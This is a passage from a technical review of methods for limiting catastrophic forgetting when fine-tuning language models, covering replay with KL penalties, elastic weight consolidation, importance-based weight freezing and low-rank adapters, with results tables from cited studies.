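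These results are hard to reconcile with those of Riemer and colleagues, who reduced forgetting by two thirds with next-token loss on substitute web text. Their fine-tuning may have done so much damage that training on any varied text helped. Next-token loss on substitute text is the riskiest combination, and a developer who uses it needs to compare the result with a run without replay. The three tests of old abilities in the Verilog experiment are normally multiple-choice, and Joshi and colleagues found that such tests can miss most of the damage to written answers. Replaying text that resembles pretraining data may not protect a chat model's ability to follow instructions.

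Riemer and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, but they applied it to the new task's prompts instead of old text, and in the direction KL(current ‖ original). The table gives averages over the four model sizes. Forgetting is in points on the six general tests. The gain is in points of similarity to the reference answers, and similarity started at about 81.

| Training | Forgetting | Gain on the new task |
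|---|---|---|
| No replay or penalty | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Penalty of 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Equal replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Equal replay, penalty of 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Equal replay, penalty of 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

A penalty on the new prompts resists the changes the update is meant to make, so a strong one reduces learning. At a strength of 0.1 without replay, the penalty eliminated forgetting, but the gain fell to 0.7. The weakest penalty did not reduce learning and, combined with replay, cut forgetting by more than 80%. A KL loss on old text conflicts less with the update, because the model can change its answers about Verilog while its predictions about Cinderella stay the same.

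### When the model has no spare capacity

Replay can preserve old material only if the model has room for the new material too. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that transformers can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights could hold at most 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes, however much text it trained on.

The researchers pretrained two models of this size on a mixture of English and Spanish, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The briefly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. For the heavily trained model, a stronger penalty preserved more English but limited how much Spanish it learned, and no penalty strength avoided this trade-off.

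In a related experiment, models of various sizes were trained to reach the same loss on the new text. With a weak penalty, every model reached it but forgot severely. With a strong penalty, the smallest and most heavily trained models had still not reached it after 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. This points to limited capacity as another reason, besides the sharp curvature described earlier, why heavily pretrained models can be hard to update. Smaller steps can help with curvature but can't add capacity.

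It is unclear how often this limit matters in practice. Some small released models were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, well beyond the 17,000 in this experiment, but Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct evidently still had room to learn Verilog with almost no forgetting. When Marek and colleagues varied both replay and model size, replay also reduced forgetting by much more than a larger model did. A developer can suspect a capacity limit if every increase in the replay weight reduces learning on the new task, even with a low learning rate and plenty of steps. The developer can then use a larger model or decide what loss is acceptable.

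### Better results on the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also improve performance on the new task, even though it takes up part of every batch. They trained models with 150 million weights on a total of 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million were distinct tokens of the new material. For a fair comparison, they tuned the learning rate and the number of repetitions for ordinary fine-tuning and kept the total number of training steps the same, shortening pretraining to make room for replay.

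The paper reports the benefit as data efficiency, which is how many times more new data ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss. With the best replay share, data efficiency was 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. (A figure caption assigns the 1.87 to mathematics instead.) An efficiency of 1.87 means 4 million tokens with replay were worth about 7.5 million without it.

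Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay helps. The loss briefly jumps when fine-tuning begins. Replay makes the change of data less abrupt and gives the model more steps to recover. Replay may also prevent overfitting, which is likely when a model is trained on a small dataset dozens of times. They illustrate this with a simple linear model that has more parameters than there are new examples. When it is fitted only to the new examples, it learns their random noise, and adding old examples reduces the error. A well-chosen penalty on large weights works even better than replay in that model, but such penalties did little for the language models.

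The benefit of replaying old data depends on how unfamiliar the new data is. When the researchers moved three quarters of the new data into pretraining, replay during fine-tuning no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Bethune and colleagues also found that when new text was scarce, a little replay lowered the loss on it, particularly in small models, but too much replay raised that loss.

Kotha and Liang tested the idea on models with 8 billion weights in two areas that were probably rare in the original training data. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to navigate websites from human demonstrations and reached 32.9% accuracy without replay. Mixing in general instruction data improved this by up to 4.5%, more than adding demonstrations from another web navigation dataset did. The score compares the model's actions with recorded human ones, so it doesn't directly measure how many tasks the model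 would complete on live websites. In the other test, the base model trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, and replaying general web text raised its accuracy on Basque commonsense questions by up to 2%. Both tests used replay data that was a substitute for Llama's original training data, and the Basque run used ordinary next-token training on it. So substitute text can help the model learn the new task, even though it made forgetting worse in the Verilog experiment.

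### Cost and timing

If a share *r* of the training data is old, training on all the new data takes 1 / (1 − *r*) times as many steps as it would without the old data. That is 1% more steps when 1% of the data is old, 25% more at 20%, and twice as many at 50%. Riemer and colleagues tried up to seven old examples for each new one, which makes an update take eight times as many steps. A KL loss also requires an extra pass through the original model to get its predictions for the replayed text.

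Replay can shorten training by making a higher learning rate safe. In small models learning Spanish, Marek and colleagues found that halving an already low rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach a given loss but did little more to reduce forgetting. When each batch mixed old and new text, the models could train at a high rate, reach the same loss much sooner and still forget little. The learning rate search is therefore worth repeating after adding replay, since the best rate without replay may be lower than necessary with it.

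A developer who updates a model many times can also choose when to replay each old example. *MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from human study schedules. It gives every stored example a "memory strength" that decays over time, and decays faster when the model's loss on that example is high. Replaying the example resets its strength to 1 and slows its later decay. Examples with lower strength are more likely to be replayed, and the intervals between replay sessions grow as training continues.

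On sequences of three tasks, this raised the average scores of three models by 1.4 to 1.7 points over replay at fixed intervals and took 5% more time. The evidence for the expanding schedule is weaker, because it has the least forgetting of the three schedules compared in one of the paper's tables and the most in another. The two tables on the size of the store also give different scores, though in both the benefit levels off beyond about 2,000 examples.

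Another refinement is self-synthesized rehearsal, which Huang, Cui and colleagues proposed in 2024. It prompts the model to write new examples of earlier tasks, which then serve as replay data. Marek and colleagues point out that such methods rely on the model's ability to learn from its prompt, which their own unprompted sampling does not need. But prompting gives the developer more control over which abilities the text covers, which matters if the model must keep a particular skill. A simpler first attempt is to draw old examples at random from a varied store and mix them in at a constant rate, which also gives a baseline for judging both refinements.

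## Penalizing changes to important weights

A weight penalty uses old data only once, before the update, to estimate how much each weight matters to what the model can already do, whereas replay uses old text at every training step. Training then penalizes moving each weight away from its old value, with a larger penalty for weights that matter more. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues developed the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for small networks in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016).

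### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Write θ for the weights, A for the old data and B for the new data. If A and B are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule says that

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The best weights for both datasets maximize the left side. On the right, the first term is the loss on the new data with its sign reversed, and the last term does not depend on the weights. Only the middle term, the old posterior, involves the old data, A. It describes which weights are plausible given A.

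Nobody can compute this posterior for a real network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centered on the old weights θ*, treating each weight as independent of the others. Up to a constant, the logarithm of such a Gaussian is −½ F*ᵢ* (θ*ᵢ* − θ*ᵢ**)² summed over the weights. F*ᵢ* is the precision, or one divided by the variance, and it is high when the old data allows only a narrow range of values for weight *i*. Maximizing the posterior then means minimizing

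loss = new loss + (λ/2) × sum over weights of F*ᵢ* (θ*ᵢ* − θ*ᵢ**)²

where λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. For the precision, EWC uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

F*ᵢ* = average over old examples of (∂ log p(*y* | *x*) / ∂θ*ᵢ*)²

A weight's importance is its average squared gradient. Near a minimum of the old loss, this approximates the second derivative, so the penalty is an estimate of how much the old loss will rise. The penalty corresponds to the curvature term described earlier, with only the diagonal of the Hessian kept.

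Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight left it too little freedom to learn the later ones. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and retained the old ones. EWC also allowed one network to learn several Atari games in sequence, though it scored lower than ten separate networks trained on one game each. In a paper with the same title as the original, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and again found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly weakened learning.

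### An example with two weights

Suppose an update changes one weight by *u* and another by *v*. The old loss rises by ½(*u*² + *v*²/8), so the first weight is eight times as important as the second. The new loss is ½(1 − *u* − *v*)², which starts at 0.5 and reaches zero when the two changes add up to 1.

| Training | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Final new loss | Rise in old loss |
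|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Equal penalty of 0.5 on both weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| EWC with λ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.045 |

Without a penalty, gradient descent changes both weights equally because they contribute equally to the new task. An equal penalty on both weights makes both changes smaller. EWC puts most of the change in the less important weight, so it causes less forgetting than the equal penalty and reaches a lower loss on the new task.

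Penalizing changes to all weights equally, often called an L2 penalty, requires no old data or Fisher values. Another alternative, synaptic intelligence, estimates each weight's importance during the original training. It adds up how much the weight's movements lowered the loss, then divides by the square of the total distance the weight moved. This requires a record of those movements, which someone who starts from another developer's finished model doesn't have.

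### What changes at language-model scale

EWC assumes the old data is available for computing the Fisher values. Language-model developers usually have to substitute public data, and their choice of dataset determines what the penalty protects. For example, Fisher values computed on multiple-choice science questions may be low for weights that matter mainly for refusing dangerous requests.

EWC also needs extra memory, because it stores a copy of the old weights and one Fisher value per weight. At two bytes per value, these take up 28 GB for a model with 7 billion weights. Full fine-tuning with Adam can already take about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB, so EWC increases memory use by roughly a quarter.

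The diagonal approximation also ignores interactions between weights. Suppose changing two weights by *u* and *v* raises the old loss by ½(*u* + *v*)². Raising one weight by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 leaves the loss unchanged, while raising both by 0.5 increases it by 0.5. The diagonal penalty is 0.25 in both cases. Storing every interaction would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers for a model with 7 billion weights.

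Penalties accumulate over a series of updates. In *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add up the Fisher values from all earlier tasks and use a single penalty centered on the latest weights, which avoids counting old tasks twice. But the combined penalty still grows, making the weights harder to change. *NORACL* (2026) repeats a derivation for a simple network of fixed size in which the share of new information that EWC can store falls as a power of the number of tasks.

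### When the importance estimates are wrong

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that EWC's importance estimates were too low for some weights. They trained a network on one Atari game and added noise only to weights that, according to the Fisher values, had no effect on its output. The noise should have been harmless, but it lowered the score as much as noise spread over all the weights in inverse proportion to their estimated importance.

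In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) identify one reason elastic weight consolidation (EWC) can fail to protect important weights. In a classifier's last layer, the Fisher value of the weights for the correct answer is proportional to (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer. This factor is 0.16 when *p* is 0.6 but 0.0001 when *p* is 0.99. The examples the model has learned best therefore add almost nothing to EWC's estimate of which weights matter, and the weights those examples rely on are left almost unprotected.

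Part of the problem is that most implementations take a shortcut and calculate the Fisher information from the answers in the dataset, although strictly it averages over answers sampled from the model. With two possible answers and *p* at 0.99, sampling would give an average factor of 0.0099, about a hundred times larger than the dataset's answer gives. This is still small because a tiny change in the weights has little effect on a confident answer, but an update can move the weights much further.

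To fix this, Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the model's scores before converting them to probabilities, but only while estimating importance. In the two-answer example, the correct answer then has a probability of 0.01 and the factor becomes 0.98. The result no longer estimates the curvature of the old loss, so the change is a heuristic that the Bayesian derivation does not justify.

The corrected version of EWC worked well in tests on a vision-and-language model trained on four tasks in sequence. Accuracy on the second task, where guessing gives 50%, fell from 72.9% to 52.1% with ordinary EWC and from 72.8% to 66.5% with the corrected version. The two versions learned new tasks about equally well. The tests did not include large language models. The correction may matter less for them because their next-token predictions are often uncertain even after long training.

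Logging the size of the EWC penalty next to the training loss is a simple way to catch a penalty too small to have any effect. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that the penalty had no effect because it was only about one ten-thousandth of the training loss when the researchers computed Fisher values after the model had converged. They squared the gradients after averaging them over each batch, which let opposing gradients cancel. Squaring each example's gradient separately would probably have given larger Fisher values.

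### Full continued pretraining of Gemma 2

In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) report the most direct test on a language model. They trained all the weights of the 2-billion-weight chat version of Gemma 2 on Lithuanian web text. They estimated Fisher values from MMLU questions and tried penalty strengths of 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹². Each run took about four hours on eight H100 processors.

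Without a penalty, average accuracy on seven benchmarks dropped substantially, and the model lost much of its ability to solve school mathematics problems, a skill that the Lithuanian text did not practice. EWC reduced the loss on the English versions of all seven benchmarks, and penalty strengths above 10⁶ preserved the model's mathematical ability. EWC also improved the Lithuanian scores on five of the seven benchmarks. At a strength of 10¹², the model hardly changed.

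The study shows that EWC can work on a full language model, but not that it was needed. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the highest rate that Joshi and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-7B, which already caused severe forgetting. The penalty may have partly compensated for steps that were too large. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare EWC with replay or any other method. They also used MMLU both to estimate the weights' importance and as one of the seven tests, though the benefit on the other six does not have this problem.

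### Penalizing adapter weights

Low-rank adapters greatly reduce the computation and memory the penalty needs, because only the adapter weights need Fisher values. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) call their version LaLoRA in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three datasets that test common sense and science. One batch from each of those three datasets was enough to estimate importance. Computing the penalty added 0.006 seconds to a training step of about 0.8 seconds and used about 40 MB of extra memory.

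With its penalty strength chosen to favor retention, LaLoRA raised the average on the old tests from 60.9% to 64.9%, while accuracy on the new task fell from 24.8% to 24.0%. The strongest penalties applied equally to all weights each left the old average at 65.7%. This suggests that the original model scored about the same and that LaLoRA prevented around four fifths of the forgetting.

Comparing against the equal penalty shows what the importance estimates contribute. For each method, the table uses the penalty strength with the highest sum of old and new accuracy. Each entry lists the average accuracy on the old tasks, then the new-task score, both in percent.

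| Model and new task | No penalty | Equal penalty | LaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 60.9 / 24.8 | 62.4 / 26.2 | 65.2 / 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harder mathematics | 58.8 / 7.8 | 65.7 / 7.6 | 63.2 / 9.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 61.6 / 34.9 | 70.0 / 37.6 | 70.6 / 40.9 |

LaLoRA's sum is 2.4 points higher than the equal penalty's in the first row, 0.2 lower in the second and 3.9 higher in the third. New-task scores had standard deviations of up to 2.8 points across three seeds, so the advantage is plausible but uncertain. On the larger model, most of the improvement in retention came from having any penalty at all. Sliwa and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for the unpenalized run by new-task score alone and trained for 15 epochs, which probably made forgetting worse than necessary.

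LaLoRA's importance estimates miss many of the adapter's weights. An adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and one of them starts at zero so that the model is initially unchanged. This makes the gradient of every weight in the other matrix exactly zero when LaLoRA measures importance. In the main experiment, 2.75 million of the 4.59 million adapter weights had an importance of zero, so the penalty did not restrict changes to them. An estimate that includes some interactions between weights did no better than the diagonal estimate, which ignores them.

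Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by penalizing the product of the two matrices, which is the actual change to the model. They tested this on an image classifier that learned ten tasks in sequence. Its final accuracy was 83.0% without a penalty, 86.4% with separate penalties on the two matrices, and 87.9% with a penalty on the product. Penalizing the product needed 6 GB of extra memory, compared with 4 GB for separate penalties, because it requires storing a Fisher value for every weight in the full matrices. In a large language model, this would cancel much of the memory saving that adapters provide.

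### Training only the weights that the new task needs

Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, turn the idea around. Their method, PIECE, estimates which weights matter to the new task, trains the top 0.1% and freezes the rest. It needs no old data. One version ranks weights by Fisher value. The other, PIECE-S, uses

score = |average gradient| / √(average squared gradient + a small constant)

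This score favors weights that the new examples push in the same direction. If four examples have gradients of 3, −3, 3 and −3, the Fisher value is 9 but the score is zero, because the gradients cancel out. Gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a Fisher value of 1 but a score close to the maximum of 1.

The researchers trained models on the eight TRACE tasks and used HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to test an ability the models already had. The table shows their results, averaged over three task orders.

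| Method | Llama3-8B, programming | Llama3-8B, TRACE tasks | Qwen3-14B, programming | Qwen3-14B, TRACE tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2 | 29.7 | 59.8 | 44.9 |
| EWC | 0.8 | 34.7 | 58.1 | 45.0 |
| Replay | 0.4 | 40.0 | 55.9 | 49.1 |
| Low-rank adapter | 28.7 | 40.8 | 48.6 | 38.4 |
| PIECE-S | 34.2 | 46.5 | 58.9 | 50.9 |

On Llama, PIECE-S preserved programming far better than EWC or replay. However, EWC and replay had no access to the model's original training data, so they could protect the earlier TRACE tasks but had little information about what to preserve for programming. Other results on TRACE suggest that scores near zero may also reflect a change in answer format more than lost ability.

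The Qwen results better show the effect of gentler training, because Qwen was trained for one epoch per task instead of five. Full fine-tuning then preserved programming ability slightly better than PIECE-S did. PIECE-S still scored six points higher on the TRACE tasks, so its remaining advantage was in learning and retaining the new skills. Training more weights did not reliably help. On Llama, updating 5% of them led to worse learning and more forgetting than updating 1%.

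Importance estimates can also guide the choice of training data. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) scores candidate documents by whether their gradients fall mainly on weights that strongly affect the old abilities.

### When a penalty is worth its cost

Tuning the learning rate should come before adding any penalty. The Gemma 2, LaLoRA and PIECE experiments all lack the most useful baseline, ordinary fine-tuning with settings chosen both to improve performance on the new task and to retain earlier abilities.

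If old text or a good substitute is available, replay is usually the stronger next step. A KL loss on old text measures changes in the model's predictions throughout training, while EWC relies on a single estimate made at the starting weights, which becomes less accurate as the weights change. Replay's advantage is clearest over many updates. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught models 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence. The models retained 1.2% of the answers with plain fine-tuning, 8.1% with the best single protection against forgetting, and 34.9% with a combination of self-generated replay, self-distillation, a weight penalty and adapters merged into the model after each task. Replay and the merged adapters contributed the largest average gains.

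A penalty makes most sense for adapter training when the developer can use a small sample of old data but cannot keep it in the training mix, or when the extra steps for replay would take too much compute. It makes sense to try an equal penalty on all weights first, and to add Fisher values if that holds back learning. Either way, the developer needs to search for the penalty strength, λ, in factors of ten, because useful values depend on the scale of the gradients and do not transfer between projects. In *GAIN* (2026), for example, raising λ from 10³ to 10⁵ on adapters for GPT-2 Large turned 3.3% forgetting into an 11.7% improvement on earlier domains, but the model adapted less to the new ones. For full fine-tuning of a large model, EWC is worth its extra memory only if it beats both a lower learning rate and a modest amount of replay in a trial run.

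## Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight penalty, by contrast, lets every weight change but discourages some changes. Developers mostly use LoRA to save memory. The evidence that it reduces forgetting is mixed, despite its reputation for doing so.

For a frozen weight matrix W with *m* rows and *n* columns, LoRA uses

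W′ = W + (α / *r*) BA

B is an *m* × *r* matrix that starts at zero, and A is an *r* × *n* matrix. The developer chooses the rank *r* and a scaling constant α. After training, the developer can add the product BA to W permanently or store it as a separate file.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. Rank-16 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-2-7B have about 40 million weights in total. Training them takes about 14.6 GB of memory (0.6 GB for the adapters and 14 GB for the frozen model), compared with 112 GB for full fine-tuning.

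### Why a low rank might limit forgetting

When a layer receives an input vector *x*, the adapter adds (α / *r*) B(A*x*) to the output. A*x* is a list of *r* numbers, each the dot product of *x* with one row of A. At rank 16, the adapter adds nothing when *x* is perpendicular to all 16 rows. If *x* has 4,096 dimensions, such inputs form a subspace of at least 4,080 dimensions, so an adapter could in principle change how a model handles contracts without affecting how it handles recipes.

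However, ordinary LoRA training does not keep the rows of A away from the directions that old abilities use, because the loss covers only the new data. The rank limits how many directions can change but not how much they change, and a large enough change in a single direction can do serious damage.

### The first large comparison

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. They used continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens, and instruction tuning, a form of SFT, on 73 million tokens of code and 103 million of mathematics. They measured learning with HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics, and retention of old abilities with the average score on three tests of common sense and science.

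| Training | New task, full fine-tuning | New task, rank 256 | Old abilities, full fine-tuning | Old abilities, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Instruction tuning, code | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Instruction tuning, mathematics | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.567 |

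The new-task figures are each method's best, so in some rows the learning and retention scores come from models trained for different lengths of time.

In continued pretraining on code, LoRA retained seven more points of old ability than full fine-tuning but learned more slowly. Full fine-tuning scored 0.218 on HumanEval after 4 billion tokens, and LoRA scored about the same after 20 billion. In instruction tuning on code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the new task and forgot less. Lower ranks scored well below that, reaching 0.358 at rank 16 and 0.417 at rank 64 after four epochs. In mathematics, LoRA retained only slightly more than full fine-tuning, which offered the better trade-off.

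Two features of the experiment may have affected how much forgetting it measured. All three tests of old abilities were multiple-choice, a format that barely detected the damage to written answers in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. Biderman and colleagues also ran each method only at the learning rate they had found best for learning. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have retained as much as LoRA.

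### Comparing a range of learning rates

Liu, Wang and Zhang tested this possibility in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026). They trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on the same mathematics data using full fine-tuning and LoRA, each at a range of learning rates, and evaluated checkpoints along the way. When they kept only the learning rate that produced the most learning, they reproduced the 2024 result. When they included all the rates, they could find, for every LoRA checkpoint, a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned more and forgotten less.

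This explains much of the disagreement between studies, but the 7-billion-weight test used mathematics, where LoRA had little advantage to begin with. The other comparisons used GPT-2-small, a far smaller model. In those comparisons, models forgot least for a given amount of learning when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain them, whether that was AdamW, a common variant of Adam, or Muon, a newer optimizer. A developer comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning should therefore use the base model's original optimizer if it is known.

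Yang and colleagues instead compared models trained with LoRA and full fine-tuning that had learned about equally well. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B and applied rank-16 LoRA to the attention matrices only. On MMLU, the model learned 168 questions with either method, but forgot 188 with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions, it learned 193 and forgot 286 with LoRA, and learned 191 and forgot 264 with full fine-tuning. Across four benchmarks, neither method had a consistent advantage in retention.

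### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model for classifying text, on six tasks. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy on each task, but LoRA caused less forgetting, measured by the model's predictions on a sample of its pretraining text. This advantage depended on the settings, and the researchers examined the weights to look for the reason.

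Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions in each matrix closely resembled directions in the original. After LoRA, some of the strongest were nearly perpendicular to every original direction, and Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but training on mathematics at rank 2,048 produced none.

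To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the researchers shrank them after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit did not come simply from making the weights smaller.

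Higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions. When the researchers trained RoBERTa at rank 8 on one task with a range of learning rates, the number of intruders correlated strongly with forgetting (a rank correlation of 0.97) but had no significant relationship with test accuracy. At high rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59. Counting intruders requires only the weights before and after training, so it is an easy way to choose between two adapters that perform equally well on the new task, but it can't replace tests of old abilities.

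Lowering the rank is therefore not a reliable way to prevent forgetting. In the 2024 experiments, adapters with higher ranks forgot more but also learned more. Liu and colleagues found that higher ranks generally gave a better trade-off. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) adds a penalty that spreads an adapter's change over more of its available directions. This improved both learning and retention by at least twice the normal variation between runs. Limiting the size of the adapter's change achieved much of the same gain, so part of the benefit may come from smaller changes.

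### Results on newer models

In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models on worked solutions in mathematics and medicine. They measured retention with tests of instruction following, factual question answering and reasoning, which cover more of what an assistant does than the 2024 tests did. In the table, the first number is the gain on the new task and the second is the loss of old ability, both in percentage points.

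| Model and new task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 15.3 / 12.7 | 7.2 / 7.8 | 10.1 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 7.3 / 12.6 | 1.6 / 10.9 | 3.1 / 11.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | 6.3 / 13.2 | −3.6 / 16.5 | −1.7 / 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, medicine | 2.8 / 27.0 | −3.1 / 25.0 | −2.1 / 22.3 |

Only the first row clearly fits the description "learns less and forgets less". In medicine, LoRA on Qwen forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning and learned less than half as much. On Llama, the adapters made the model worse at the task they were supposed to teach, which suggests the training settings were poor. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) points out that the benchmark used one SFT learning rate for all the adapter methods and ran each configuration only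 once.

The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA mattered much less with reinforcement learning. Trained on mathematics with GRPO, Qwen gained 12.3 points with full fine-tuning and 11.6 with LoRA at rank 8, and its old abilities improved slightly with both.

LoRA has compared less favorably when used to teach new knowledge. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5 on material from official clinical guidelines. Full fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on unrelated tests by 1.9 points with the smaller training set and 4.7 with the larger one. LoRA learned less and forgot more in both cases, and its IFEval scores fell by 11.1 and 14.1 points. Marek and colleagues also found that LoRA learned less and forgot more in a model with 205 million weights. However, they used the same low learning rate for every method, which probably put LoRA at a disadvantage.

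Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA as improvements on the original. Li and colleagues compared six adapter methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a learning rate for each method and training with three random seeds. Plain LoRA was the most consistent at limiting forgetting, which they measured as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the strongest directions of the original matrix, often caused more forgetting. When Llama was trained to code, its loss on Wikipedia rose by 0.011 with LoRA and 0.043 with PiSSA, although PiSSA scored higher on one of the two coding tests (40.5 against 37.0). DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately, usually scored slightly higher than LoRA on the new task but caused a little more forgetting.

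Li and colleagues did not include full fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether adapters protect old abilities better than training all the weights. The results are a reason to start with plain LoRA rather than a variant, particularly as few variants have been tested carefully. Among 64 papers introducing such methods, Li and colleagues found only nine that clearly documented repeated training runs for both the new method and its main rival. Only seven documented using separate validation data to choose each method's learning rate from at least three options.

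### How much an adapter can learn

The 2024 paper's other claim, that LoRA learns less, holds only under certain conditions. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with the learning rate tuned separately for each condition. On small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank adapters reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps. Lower-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

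A rough calculation shows when this is likely to happen. Text typically contains about 1 bit per token for a language model, so the code instruction set from 2024 contains about 73 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, the low end of the estimates given earlier, rank-16 adapters on Llama-2-7B can hold about 80 million bits, and rank-256 adapters about 1.3 billion. Both capacities are far below the 20 billion bits in the continued pretraining data, which fits the finding that rank 256 was enough for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. The estimate is approximate, since rank 64 had four times the capacity it seemed to need for instruction tuning and still learned less than rank 256.

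Reinforcement learning requires little capacity because each answer produces only one reward. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. If each reward carries one bit, the rewards contain about 320,000 bits in total. Even rank-1 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B have 3 million weights, and they learned as well as full fine-tuning.

These experiments measured learning but not forgetting. An adapter with enough capacity to match full fine-tuning on the new task may also cause as much forgetting.

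### Choosing the settings

Adapters should normally go on all the large weight matrices, especially the feed-forward ones, which hold most of a model's weights. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, but Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines Lab both found that models learn less that way. The number of trainable weights does not explain the difference, since rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices beat rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, though both had about the same number.

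Biderman and colleagues recommend rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning if memory allows, and they advise against LoRA for continued pretraining on billions of tokens. A much lower rank is enough for reinforcement learning.

Recommendations for α differ. Biderman and colleagues set it to twice the rank, so the multiplier α / *r* is always 2. Thinking Machines Lab keeps α at 32, which also gives a multiplier of 2 at rank 16 but only 0.125 at rank 256. The lab could not improve on this setting, but Biderman and colleagues found that at rank 256 models learned much better with an α of 512 than with 32 at every learning rate they tried. The only direct evidence on retention comes from Shuttleworth and colleagues, who found that fixing α at 8 gave the same accuracy as setting it to twice the rank but caused more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. I would set α to twice the rank when retention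 matters, and repeat the learning rate search after any change to α.

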